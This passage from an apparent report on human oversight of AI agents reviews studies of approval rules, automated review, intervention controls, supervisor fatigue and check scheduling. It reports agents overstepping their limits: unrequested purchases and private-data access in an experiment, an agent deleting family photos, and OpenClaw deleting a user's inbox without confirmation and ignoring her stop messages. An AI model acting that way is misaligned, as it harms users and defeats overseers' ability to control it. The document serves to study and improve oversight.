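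The remaining 35 people set rules before the day began, choosing "do it automatically", "ask me first" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five harmless actions, such as looking up the travel time to the airport, fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

| | Approval of every action | Automated review | User-written rules |
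|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent, including writing rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

After statistical adjustment, the rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than per-action approval (95 percent interval, 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than automated review, but that difference was no longer statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. The six-point gap between per-action approval and automated review could be due to chance. Nearly all the necessary actions went ahead in every group.

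The rules saved each person about seven prompts compared with approving each action. They didn't reliably save time in such a short session because people had to write them first. Yan expects the savings to grow with longer use.

### Why the rules protected people so little

Most of the 140 rules left the decision to the participant, with 114 set to "ask", 16 to "never" and 10 to "allow". The 35 participants faced a total of 245 overreaching actions. The "never" rules blocked 31 of these and the "allow" rules let 15 through. The other 199 went to the participants as prompts, who approved 133 of them.

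But people using per-action approval also had to decide on every action, and they approved only 40 percent of the overreach, compared with 67 percent among the rule-writers. Very little of this difference could come from "never" rules having already removed requests that their authors would have refused. If the two groups were otherwise alike, and the "never" and "allow" rules only replaced decisions that people would have made anyway, the rule-writers would have approved about 42 percent of the remaining prompts.

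Yan's experiment can't show why they approved so many more. People may have relaxed because they felt their rules had already set the boundaries, but nobody asked them. Yan recruited some of the rule-writers later, without random assignment, but that doesn't seem to explain the difference. Among the 94 people from the original random assignment, the rules did 25 points worse than per-action approval, although only 16 of them had written rules.

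The categories were also often too broad for a firm "allow" or "never". A "never" rule for spending would have blocked the taxi to the airport, while an "allow" rule would have let the assistant buy the unrequested lounge pass. For private information, "never" would have blocked both cases of overreach without blocking anything useful, yet only 10 of the 35 participants chose it and 23 chose "ask". Participants couldn't have known in advance that the assistant would have no good reason to look.

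Some participants also approved the kinds of actions they had earlier ruled out. Before the simulated day, everyone answered questions about similar actions. An "ask" rule later brought up an overreaching action of a kind the participant had said the assistant should never take 56 times, and participants approved it 24 times. They may have had good reasons to reconsider, but a "never" rule would have blocked those actions.

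All three groups reported a similarly high sense of control, so their impressions wouldn't have revealed which design protected them least. Yan suggests showing users examples of the prompts an "ask" rule will produce before they choose it. Software could also propose narrower rules, such as allowing messages to one colleague after the user has approved several.

### Why Anthropic's reviewer did better than Yan's

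Auto mode blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers, while automated review in Yan's experiment blocked only 54 percent of overreach. The 54 percent reflects the participants' decisions more than the reviewing model's. The model flagged all seven overreaching actions, but participants approved 142 (46 percent) of the 308 requests it passed to them.

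If the model had been able to refuse, none of the overreach would have gone ahead. But it also referred three necessary actions for approval, including the taxi booking, and a model that blocked everything doubtful would have stopped those too. Claude Code uses blocking despite this drawback. A block goes back to Claude first, so the user can't approve the action immediately, and Claude has to find another way or explain what it needs.

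The actions also differed. Anthropic's testers faced clearly dangerous commands, whereas some of Yan's examples of overreach, such as the $12 travel insurance, were harmless. Asking about a harmless extra makes sense because only the user knows whether they want it. If a command would wipe a shared database, asking creates a chance that the user will approve it by mistake.

Even in auto mode, users can overrule the reviewer, and approval prompts return after repeated blocks. These prompts are for actions the reviewer has already judged risky, so a careless approval is more likely to do harm than one during routine work. The Anthropic and OpenAI announcements don't report how often users approve such actions.

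## Can a person who only watches step in when it matters?

When rules and automated reviewers handle most approvals, the operator's main remaining power is to intervene. The operator can prevent harm this way only if they can see a sign of trouble, understand enough to judge it, have time to act before the effect is final, and have a control that works.

A person who only watches may notice a problem too late to prevent the harm. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) describes a user who asked Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for everyday computer work, to clean up a desktop. The user couldn't see which files the agent was removing until a folder with about 15 years of family photos disappeared. A stop button wouldn't have helped, because the user had no reason to press it before the folder disappeared.

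Some agents lack the controls a person would need to step in. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 agents, found that users can stop most of them, but that some offer no fine-grained way to do so. Two browser agents, Browser Use's agent and Perplexity's Comet, gave users no way to get involved while a task was running.

### An email with a 30-second delay

Suppose an agent emails a client the wrong price, and the mail service holds every outgoing message for 30 seconds. The user has to notice the message, judge whether it is right and cancel it within that time. Their phone buzzes after 3 seconds, and they open the message at 10 seconds, spot the wrong price at 22 and press "cancel" at 26. If they had needed a minute to look up the right price, the email would have gone out before they knew it was wrong.

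The user could intervene in five ways, and each does something different before and after the email leaves.

| Intervention | During the 30 seconds | After the email has gone |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Stops the countdown while the user checks the price | Holds back the agent's next messages |
| Correcting | Changes the price before the email goes out | Takes a second email with the right price |
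| Taking over | Lets the user write the reply | Lets the user handle the client from then on |
| Undoing | Cancels the sending and returns the draft | Usually impossible |
| Shutting down | Stops the agent, but perhaps not the email | Stops any further emails |

Pausing is most useful to someone who is unsure, because it gives them more time to judge. Shutting down the agent, though it sounds like the most powerful option, does not stop the email if the mail service runs the countdown.

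A short delay also protects only users who are watching their messages. Suppose a user has turned off notifications, checks messages every ten minutes, and needs 20 seconds to read one and cancel it. With a 30-second delay, they would have to check within the first 10 seconds, a chance of 10 in 600, or less than 2 percent. A ten-minute delay would raise the chance to 97 percent, but every reply would arrive ten minutes later. Yan suggests short countdowns for reversible actions, where a user who misses the countdown can still undo the result.

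A person who steps in also needs time to take control. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends measuring how long a person takes to acknowledge an agent's request for help, how long they take to gain competent control, and what the agent does in the meantime. The first two times can differ greatly, because a person can press "take over" in a second and still need ten minutes to work out what the agent has done.

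### The agent that kept deleting email

Intervention can fail because of the control alone, as it did in February 2026 for Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab. She was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer and can manage their email. She had told it to confirm before acting, but it began deleting her inbox without doing so.

Krebs on Security (2026) describes screenshots in which Yue ordered the agent by instant message to stop. The agent kept going. "I couldn't stop it from my phone," she wrote, and she had to run to the computer where it was working.

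Yue called it a "rookie mistake", according to Ahmed's *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (2026). She had first tried the agent on a small "toy" inbox, where it behaved well for weeks, before using it on her real one. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* explains that the real inbox was so large that the agent had to condense its record of the conversation to stay within the AI model's limits, and in doing so it dropped her instruction to ask first. Anthropic warns of the same weakness in Claude Code. As another precaution, Yue had removed all the instructions she could find that told the agent to be proactive, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*.

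Yue had the attention and expertise to see and understand the problem at once. Her stop messages failed because they were requests, which work only if the agent reads them and complies. By the time she reached a control that didn't depend on its compliance, the agent had removed hundreds of emails. Some of the damage was probably reversible, since the agent had moved messages to the trash or the archive, and email services usually keep trashed messages for a while.

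A rule blocking deletion would have worked without her stepping in. A stop command that the surrounding software carries out itself, without passing it to the AI model, would also have worked. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* quotes the agent's later apology and its promise that it wouldn't happen again. That promise offered no more protection than the original instruction, because both were just text in a conversation.

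The incident suggests that a successful trial on a small task is weak evidence about a large one, because the size of the inbox caused the failure and the toy version couldn't reproduce it. The account comes from Yue's own posts, and one incident doesn't show how often such failures happen.

### Six levels of intervention

Yue needed an emergency stop, but most problems need a milder response. In *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, Herrmann (2026) argues that people need an option between shutting a system down and letting it run. He uses "intervention" only for temporary changes, after which the automation resumes.

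Herrmann's example is the automatic brake in a truck, which can trigger when a car joins the motorway close in front. Some drivers switch the brake off near slip roads and then forget to switch it back on. Herrmann proposes a button that suspends the brake for a set time and signals when it is working again.

He sorts interventions into six levels by the mental effort they take. The table gives one of his examples at each level for continuous control, as in a car or a smart home, and one for separate decisions, as in a warehouse that orders and ships goods.

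| Level | What the person does | Continuous control | Separate decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Interrupts the system or rejects its result for now | Stops automatic parking until a group of children has passed | Delays one order until a storm has passed |
| 2 | Takes over, or changes the result | Drives by hand past a construction site | Enters special requirements caused by an emergency |
| 3 | Changes data, limits or rules for the present occasion | Has the car slow down through beautiful scenery | Enters a rule that certain goods no longer have priority |
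| 4 | Makes a change as an experiment and watches the effect | Raises an alarm threshold to see whether a heating warning was necessary | Avoids one route to see whether deliveries get faster at rush hour |
| 5 | Changes how the system will act for a future period or type of case | Reduces the garden watering for several days | Delays certain orders until a supplier updates its warranties |
| 6 | Changes several linked processes and allows for side effects | Delays several appliances until the sun is back | Holds an order until a court rules, though other deliveries depend on it |

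One problem can call for intervention at several levels. Suppose a maintenance system warns that a pump is about to fail because its pressure fluctuates. The plant operator can ignore the warning and keep a spare pump ready (level 1), or raise the limit for normal fluctuation (level 3). She can also apply the new limit to old cases to check that the system would still have flagged the pumps that failed (level 4).

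Herrmann treats frequent intervention as a sign that someone should change the system permanently. If drivers press the button to suspend the brake at every slip road, the truck should suspend it there by itself and warn them. He also points out that many employees will reject an AI system's result only if their employer backs them. A technician who wrongly ignores a maintenance warning may have to explain why a pump broke.

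He derived the levels from a psychological theory about planning, not from experiments, and their order is debatable. He puts taking over at only level 2 because people can often rely on familiar routines, such as driving. That assumes they still have those routines and know what is happening around them. Research on automation since the 1980s gives reasons to doubt both.

### Bainbridge and the out-of-the-loop problem

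The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the difficulty in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a short paper about industrial plants. She argued that engineers automate whatever they can and leave the operator with the rest, which is mostly watching for faults and taking over when the automation can't handle a situation.

People are badly suited to monitoring. Bainbridge cited research showing that even a motivated person can't keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Taking over requires skills that fade without practice, and operators usually have to do it when something unusual has gone wrong, which is when they need those skills most. They also have to know the current state of the plant. Bainbridge noted that operators who ran plants by hand would arrive up to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was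 doing, but an operator responding to an alarm has no time to do this.

The most reliable systems may need the best-trained operators, because their operators get the least practice. Bainbridge also worried that later supervisors of automated plants would never learn the work by hand, as the first ones had.

Later researchers named this the out-of-the-loop problem. People who supervise automation are slower or worse at taking over than people who have been doing the work themselves. Endsley and Kiris tested this in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995). Participants solved navigation problems with an expert system (a program that applies stored rules), at levels of control ranging from fully manual to fully automatic. The program then failed, and they had to continue alone.

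People who had relied on more automation understood the situation less well, and those with a poorer understanding took longer to decide after the failure. The people who had relied on more automation perceived the basic facts about as well as the others but had a weaker grasp of what the facts meant. Endsley and Kiris attributed this to the change from working actively to watching passively. Keeping people more involved in the decisions reduced the problem. Many agents show the user a running list of their actions, but a user could read the whole list without understanding the situation well enough to take over.

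Onnasch and colleagues combined the results of 18 experiments in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (2014). More automation generally improved results and reduced workload when the automation worked, but made people perform worse when it failed. This harm was most likely once the automation went beyond analysing information to selecting actions, and today's agents are well past that point. Jamieson and Skraaning's doubts about applying such models to complex systems apply here too.

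A pilot may have only seconds to take over while the plane keeps moving, but a developer can usually pause a coding agent, read what it has done and restore an earlier version. When the work is reversible, being out of the loop mostly causes delay. When the agent sends emails, moves money or changes a live system, the developer's position is closer to the pilot's.

### What experienced users do

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), a study of Claude Code, found that experienced users neither kept approving each action nor stopped supervising altogether. If watching were useless, we might expect them to do one or the other.

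| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | About 20% (fewer than 50 sessions) | Over 40% (about 750 sessions) |
| Turns in which the user interrupts Claude | About 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% |

A turn is the work Claude does between receiving an instruction and stopping. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but by early January one in a thousand ran for more than 45 minutes.

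Anthropic interprets the figures as a change of strategy. New users check each action first, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let Claude work and step in when something goes wrong, perhaps because they have learned where it tends to fail. The company concludes that good oversight means being able to intervene when it matters, and that rules requiring people to approve every action would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer.

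The other reading is that people supervise less. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that even experienced users let Claude work without interruption more than 90 percent of the time. The share of sessions without manual approval rose by more than 20 percentage points, while interruptions rose by only four. Anthropic estimated that, on its wider service for developers, people were involved in some way in 87 percent of actions on the simplest tasks but 67 percent on complex ones.

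Like the 97 percent approval rate, these figures can't settle the question, because they don't show which turns needed an interruption. Many interruptions also had little to do with preventing harm. Claude sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions by reason: 32 percent supplied missing technical context or a correction, 17 percent came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7 percent the user already had enough help to continue alone.

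The two groups may also differ in more than experience. The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions before the study appeared had averaged about five a day, and such heavy users probably differed from casual ones from the start. Anthropic adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that everyone using Claude Code at the time started on manual approval. Anthropic has since made automated review the default, so a repeat of the study would probably give different results.

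An independent dataset shows less change. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 coding sessions, mostly with Claude Code, from developers who had agreed to publish their logs. Users interrupted 4.5 percent of turns, and that rate was stable over time. They objected much more often once the agent had finished, correcting it, rejecting its work or reporting a failure after about 46 percent of prompts.

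Users objected about as often when the agent had written more than 99 percent of the finished code as when they had written some or all of it themselves. So people who hand over nearly all the writing still pay some attention. But their code contained more security flaws.

| Who wrote the code | New security flaws per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|
| The developer alone | 0.12 |
| The developer and the agent | 0.15 |
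| The agent, almost entirely | 0.47 |

The agent's share of the work may not explain the whole gap, because an automatic scanner counted these flaws and the projects may have differed in other ways. The gap probably exists partly because users react to what they can see. They complain within seconds about a button that does nothing, but they don't notice a security hole until someone looks for it or exploits it.

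An agent can show a watcher when to step in by stopping to ask. Anthropic found that Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and that on complex tasks it asked more often than people interrupted. Baumann and colleagues found that people interrupted more often than Claude Code asked, which it did in only about 3 percent of turns. Their sample consists of early adopters working on open-source projects, who may give different instructions from Anthropic's customers.

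Outside programming, some evidence suggests that people give an agent more freedom as they use it. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (2026) examined posts by OpenClaw users, who kept giving their agents more access. One user was getting their agent a phone number and a debit card. People who post about an agent are probably more enthusiastic than most users, and the posts can't show how closely they watched it.

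The usage data show that experienced people still step in, but not whether they do so at the right moments. Researchers could test this directly by planting harmless but visible mistakes in sessions with automatic approval and counting how many users stop the agent in time. This test would resemble Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands.

### Does supervising wear down the supervisor?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) make a stronger version of Bainbridge's argument in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. They claim that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that supervising an agent weakens the abilities needed to supervise it.

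One argument starts with the load on the user, who has to pursue their own goal while also checking the agent's plans, tools and results, which appear faster than anyone can read them. People cope by taking shortcuts, such as trusting fluent text or assuming that code is correct once it passes its tests. Approval fatigue adds to the problem. People also do less of the underlying work, so their skill and judgment fade and they find later mistakes harder to spot, while beginners may never acquire the skill.

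Mitchell and colleagues also warn of a possible feedback loop. Companies often train and evaluate AI systems partly on what users approve. If tired users approve whatever is easy to skim, training could favour agents that produce confident, simplified summaries, which would make careless approval even easier. They don't present a case in which this has happened.

The evidence for the rest of the paper's argument varies in strength. Fading attention and lost skill need separate evidence, because attention that fades over an afternoon should recover after a break, while lost skill may take months of practice to rebuild. Much of the research the paper cites is also about people who used AI to do a task, not people who supervised an agent. For example, one study found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with an AI model, but this does not show that they would miss an agent's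 mistakes.

Some of the best evidence of lost skill comes from medicine. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied four centres in Poland that had begun using AI to highlight possible growths on the screen during bowel examinations. Doctors still did some examinations without the AI, and the researchers compared those from the three months after its introduction with examinations from the three months before.

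| | Before regular AI use | After regular AI use |
|---|---|---|
| Examinations without AI | 795 | 648 |
| Share in which doctors found an adenoma | 28.4% | 22.4% |

An adenoma is a growth that can turn into cancer. The drop was 6 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval from 1.6 to 10.5. The doctors were experienced and had used the AI for only a few months.

The study wasn't randomised, so patients examined without AI in the second period may have differed from those in the first. The centres were also busier after the AI arrived, and tired doctors might find fewer growths. If the drop does reflect lost skill, it is worrying because the doctors did more than supervise. They still steered the instrument and looked at every image, and the AI only helped them look. The study measured how well they worked without the AI, which matters if the AI breaks down, but not whether they noticed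 its mistakes.

### Ways to keep supervisors alert

Mitchell and colleagues recommend combining several remedies. Companies that build agents could design software that has people record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation, or that groups related actions so a person can judge them as a whole. Organisations that use agents could schedule breaks, rotate staff between tasks and have them regularly do the work without AI. They could also avoid appointing a reviewer who benefits when the output is approved.

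Another proposal is to plant known errors in an agent's work and see whether the supervisor catches them. A missed error could trigger a break or retraining. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* recommends a similar test, in which the software blocks the planted action before it takes effect. Unlike most other remedies, planted errors show whether supervision is working without relying on a tired person to notice their own fatigue.

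These measures have drawbacks. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that tracking how quickly someone reviews an agent's work is a form of workplace surveillance, and that an employer could use the data to judge performance. Staff who know the software times their reviews might just leave the page open longer. There is also some evidence that people dislike designs that make them rely on AI less. Mitchell and colleagues draw their remedies from earlier research on other kinds of automation and add a few new ideas, but they don't test the combination on people who supervise agents.

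It also answers three objections, one of which is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise, often in the middle of a long plan. They also think agents are improving too quickly for people to catch up. The first point is convincing, but the second is harder to judge. Anthropic's figures suggest people change how they supervise within months, but don't show whether they get better at it.

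Another objection is that better tools will solve the problem by explaining what the agent did and why. Better approval screens did help the volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' experiment, though each decision took longer. Mitchell and colleagues partly accept the objection, but they argue that explanations can be wrong or make people trust a system too much, and that no screen can fix an exhausting shift or a reviewer who doesn't know the subject.

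The last objection, that supervision will become unnecessary once AI systems reliably do what people want, depends on a reliability that nobody has yet shown. Laws and safety policies also require human oversight now. Mitchell and colleagues doubt that training on users' preferences will produce reliable systems, since users tend to prefer fluent and agreeable answers even when those answers make them less careful. A supervisor who had to correct an agent only once a year would be in the position Bainbridge described, out of practice when the fault appeared.

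## How often should a person check, given what checking costs?

It is usually best to check an agent's work at intervals, rather than after every step or only at the end. An operator who checks every step spends most of the time checking, while one who waits until the end may find that an early mistake has spoiled everything after it. The best interval depends on how reliable the agent is, how long a check takes and how much work a mistake would ruin.

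### Where the operator's time goes

An operator supervising an agent spends time reading what it did or proposes to do, deciding whether that is acceptable, waiting while it works, getting back into other work after being interrupted by a question, and repairing errors. An arrangement that reduces the time spent on one of these often increases the time spent on another.

| Arrangement | What costs the operator most | What it saves |
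|---|---|---|
| Approving every operation | Constant interruptions and many small decisions | Repairs, because an error that the operator notices goes no further |
| Approving a plan | Reading and judging a long document before any result exists | Interruptions while the agent works |
| Watching the agent work | Waiting, with attention on the screen | Decisions, unless something goes wrong |
| Standing rules or automated review | Writing the rules and sorting out wrong blocks | Most interruptions |
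| Checking only the finished work | A long read, a search for the error and a wait while the agent redoes the rest | Interruptions |

People can easily overlook some of these costs when they estimate how much time an agent saves. In *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), GPT-5 read records of coding sessions and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the work that succeeded. Its instructions excluded failed or abandoned work, setting up and managing agents, and explaining code that the agent had just written. An engineer who wrote the code alone would not have needed to manage agents or have the code explained.

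### A simple model

Suppose a task has n steps. The agent spends s minutes on each step and gets it right with probability p. After every k steps, a person spends c minutes checking that block. If the block contains an error, the agent redoes the whole block.

One attempt at a block takes ks minutes of work and c minutes of checking. All k steps are right with probability p^k, so a block needs 1/p^k attempts on average, just as a die needs six rolls on average to show a six. The task has n/k blocks, which gives:

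Expected time = (n/k) × (ks + c) ÷ p^k = n(s + c/k) ÷ p^k

A longer interval spreads the cost of each check over more steps, so c/k falls. But a longer block is more likely to contain an error, so p^k falls too, and dividing by a smaller p^k raises the total.

In an example task with 30 steps, each step takes half a minute and each check takes one minute. An agent that never made a mistake would finish the steps in 15 minutes, excluding checks.

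| When the person checks | Total minutes if p = 0.95 | Of which checking | Total minutes if p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After every step | 47.4 | 31.6 | 45.5 |
| Every 5 steps | 27.1 | 7.8 | 22.1 |
| Every 10 steps | 30.1 | 5.0 | 19.9 |
| Every 15 steps | 36.7 | 4.3 | 19.8 |
| Only at the end | 74.5 | 4.7 | 21.6 |

If each step has a 95 percent chance of being correct (p = 0.95), checking every fifth step takes 27 minutes, compared with 47 for checking every step and about 75 for checking only at the end. The chance of 30 correct steps in a row is only 21 percent, so an operator who waits until the end has to send the whole task back almost four times on average.

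The exact best interval, k, is the positive solution of sk² + ck = c ÷ (−ln p). It is 5.3 steps when p = 0.95 and 13.1 when p = 0.99. When errors are rare, k is close to the square root of c ÷ (s(1 − p)), so cutting the error rate to a hundredth lengthens the best interval only about tenfold.

The choice of interval also matters less with a better agent. With p = 0.99, any interval between 10 steps and the whole task adds at most two minutes compared with the best one, while checking every step still more than doubles the time.

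### What the model assumes

The formula treats every check as perfect, every error as independent of the others, and every step as something the agent can redo.

Errors often aren't independent. An agent that has misunderstood the request will probably repeat the mistake when it redoes the block, until someone explains what they meant. An early check is then worth more than the formula implies, because one correction can prevent a series of errors.

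Some steps can't be undone. If step 12 sends an email to a client, a person has to check just before that step. A check after step 15 comes too late, even if the interval suits the other steps.

A check of 30 steps also takes longer than a check of one. If each step adds 12 seconds of reading to the basic minute, the best interval at p = 0.95 falls from 5.3 steps to 4.6. Interruptions lengthen the best interval. An operator who needs an extra minute to get back into other work after each check spends two minutes on each check instead of one, and should check about every seven steps.

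Finally, the formula adds the agent's time to the operator's, as if the operator sat and waited. Someone who does other work in the meantime may care only about the minutes spent checking. At p = 0.95, checking about every 15 steps minimizes those minutes, but the task then takes almost ten minutes longer than with a check every five steps. So a person who needs the result soon should check more often than one who is busy with other work.

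### Where to put the checks

Checking at fixed intervals is rarely ideal, because some steps are riskier than others. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2026) allows checks at any point in the task. It extends Horvitz's approach, which applies thresholds to one decision at a time, to a series of steps that depend on one another.

They began by watching eight people use three commercial agents for jobs such as booking a hotel and turning invoices into a spreadsheet. In a typical error, the agent's description didn't match its action, such as when it reported choosing 4 July but selected 9 July. Most people first checked whether the final result was right, then went through the steps from the beginning to find the fault, told the agent how to correct it, and waited while it redid the work from that point.

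The model assigns a time to each of these stages. Suppose the operator has verified everything up to step i and will next check after step j. The expected time from there to the end of the task is:

T(i, j) = confirm(j)
+ P(steps i+1 to j are all right) × best(j)
+ the sum, for each m from i+1 to j, of P(first error is at m) × [diagnose(i+1 to m) + correct(m) + redo(m to j) + best(m−1)]

Here best(j) is the lowest expected time from step j onwards, over all possible places for the next check. It is zero once the operator has verified the last step. The probabilities come from the reliability of each step:

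P(steps i+1 to j are all right) = p(i+1) × … × p(j)

P(first error is at m) = p(i+1) × … × p(m−1) × (1 − p(m))

Confirmation always takes the operator's time. If the work is right, the task continues from step j. If not, the operator inspects each step up to the first error, and the task resumes from the last correct step, with the agent redoing everything from the error to j. The program that solves the equation works backwards from the end of the task, so it has already computed the later values when it needs them.

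The last two steps of a task in one of their image-editing simulations show how this works. Each step is right with probability 0.91, confirming takes 10 seconds, inspecting a step takes 3 and redoing one takes 10. The time to explain a correction can be left out because every error needs a correction no matter when the operator finds it. With one step left, the average time is T = 10 + 0.09 × (3 + 10 + T), which gives 12.3 seconds. With two steps left, a single check at the end takes 15.8 seconds on average and a check after each step takes 24.5, so the operator should let both steps run before checking.

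Over a longer task, the schedule depends on where errors are more likely. Zhou and colleagues tested a 16-step task in which four steps in the middle were 75 percent reliable and the rest were at least 90 percent reliable. The program placed more checks around the four weaker steps. When confirming took longer, it spread the checks out.

### The study of 48 people

Zhou and colleagues then had 48 people from a university supervise a simulated agent as it filled a shopping cart, edited an image and played the cooking game Overcooked. Each person did every kind of task twice, once with the model's schedule of checks and once with a check only at the end. The agent worked at a fixed speed and made planted errors, so chance differences in its performance couldn't favour either arrangement.

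The average time fell 13.54 percent, from 265 seconds to 229, and 81 percent of participants preferred the intermediate checks. About three-quarters disagreed that these checks disrupted their work. Each check was also 38 percent quicker on average, because people had to think about only the latest steps.

The time saved depended heavily on when the agent made its error. Intermediate checks cut the time by about 29 percent when the error came early and by about 2 percent when it came in the middle. When the error came late, the checks increased the time by 4.5 percent, because the operator had already spent time confirming a series of correct steps.

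On average, participants spent 78 percent of a trial waiting for the agent to work, 13 percent confirming and 9 percent diagnosing errors. But they gave diagnosis far more weight than its share of the time. One described feeling confused about which step to look at when a mistake appeared only at the end. A model based only on time treats a minute of searching for an error the same as a minute of waiting, though the two are very different for the operator.

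The comparison also favoured intermediate checks, because six of each person's seven trials contained an error and the only alternative was a single check at the end. The study therefore can't show whether the calculated schedule is better than checking every few steps.

Participants were unreliable judges of when to check. They wanted more checks for important tasks and fewer for easy ones, but agents often made mistakes on some tasks that participants thought were easy, such as filling a shopping cart.

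### What happens as agents improve

The simulated agents got each step right between 87.5 and 93 percent of the time, depending on the task, which gave them about a one-in-three chance of finishing without a mistake. Zhou and colleagues based these rates on trial runs and published tests of earlier models. Agents in late 2026 are far more reliable, so the 13.54 percent saving shouldn't be read as an estimate for them.

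In a 16-step image-editing task, the model's recommended schedule has a check after nearly every step if reliability is 70 percent or lower. The number of checks falls quickly above 80 percent. At 99 percent, the fastest arrangement is a single check at the end, which participants disliked.

Intermediate checks are still useful with better agents, because people give those agents longer tasks. In the simple model, an agent that is 99.9 percent reliable per step needs no intermediate check in a 30-step task. In a 1,000-step task, it would finish without an error only 37 percent of the time, and the best interval between checks would be about 44 steps.

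Both models also measure an error only by the time it takes to repair. Putting the wrong filter on a photograph and paying the wrong person might each take a minute to redo, if the bank could recall the payment, so they would count equally. Zhou and colleagues suggest also counting money and other harms, and requiring a check before high-stakes actions however accurate the agent is. With a very reliable agent, checks before high-stakes actions may be nearly the only ones worth making before the task ends.

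### When checks miss errors

Real reviewers miss many errors. Suppose that in the 30-step example, with p = 0.95, a check catches only 80 percent of faulty blocks, and the operator accepts the rest.

| When the person checks | Total minutes | Chance that the finished work has no errors |
|---|---|---|
| After every step | 47 | 73% |
| Every 5 steps | 26 | 71% |
| Only at the end | 43 | 58% |

The total time with a check at the end drops from 75 minutes to 43, but only because the operator accepts faulty work that a perfect reviewer would have sent back, so a company that measured only speed would see careless checking as an improvement.

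Checking every step gives the best result in this table by a small margin. That lead holds only if the operator is as alert at the thirtieth check as at the first. If constant checking lowered the catch rate to 50 percent, the chance of a faultless result would fall to 46 percent, which is worse than with a single careful check at the end.

The same reasoning applies to approval prompts. Suppose an agent takes 100 actions, four of them dangerous. An operator who has to approve all 100 starts to skim and catches 10 percent of the dangerous ones. Now suppose the software picks only ten actions to ask about, including three of the four dangerous ones, and the operator reads these ten properly and catches half of the dangerous ones among them.

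| What the operator must approve | Dangerous actions included | Share caught | Average number caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 actions | 4 | 10% | 0.4 |
| Ten well-chosen actions | 3 | 50% | 1.5 |
| Ten actions picked at random | 0.4 | 50% | 0.2 |

The figures are illustrative, though 10 percent is between the early and late catch rates of Anthropic's testers. The 50 percent is more of a guess, but the operator still catches more with ten well-chosen prompts as long as they stop over 13 percent of the dangerous actions among them.

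Choosing which actions to check matters more than reducing the number of prompts. Ten random prompts would include 0.4 dangerous actions on average, so even an operator who never missed one would catch no more than the tired operator with 100 prompts. With the well-chosen prompts, 2.5 of the four dangerous actions still go ahead on average, including one that the operator never sees.

Some programmers already use AI to decide where to focus their checking. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) surveyed developers who review code and found that 25 percent used AI to prioritise their attention between changes, while 79 percent used it to understand the code or guide their review.

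### One reviewer, more code

An operator who supervises several agents has to divide attention among them. In the simple model with a check every five steps, an agent works for two and a half minutes and then takes the operator a minute to check. One operator can keep up with three agents. With a fourth, agents start having to wait for their checks, and the operator can shorten the wait only by checking less often or less carefully.

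*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company where this happened on a large scale. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests (proposed sets of code changes) they each completed. The study followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

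The company reached its target after ten months. The total number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each reviewer's load doubled.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| An automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |
| A human review with a written comment | About 39% | About 21% |

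People reviewed more pull requests in total. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were about 310 in April 2026. The number with a human review rose from roughly 89 to 211, and the number with a written comment rose from 39 to 65. But the number that no other person reviewed rose about ninefold, from 11 to 99.

The extra human reviews were mostly quick. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without a comment roughly doubled. Good code may need no comments, so these approvals weren't necessarily careless, but the pattern looks more like a limit on reviewers' time than a sudden improvement in the code.

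Pull requests that the company labelled as AI-written also took about 20 percent longer to go from first human review to completion than the same developers' other work in the same month, after adjustment for size. They didn't go through more rounds of revision, so the delay probably came from busy reviewers rather than worse code.

He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in quality. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed about the same, and AI-written changes weren't followed by unusually many bug fixes. This is only weak evidence that the company had been reviewing more than it needed to, because neither measure detects undiscovered security flaws or code that will be hard to maintain in two years. The company also had generous AI budgets and many new projects, so the change was unusually likely to succeed there.

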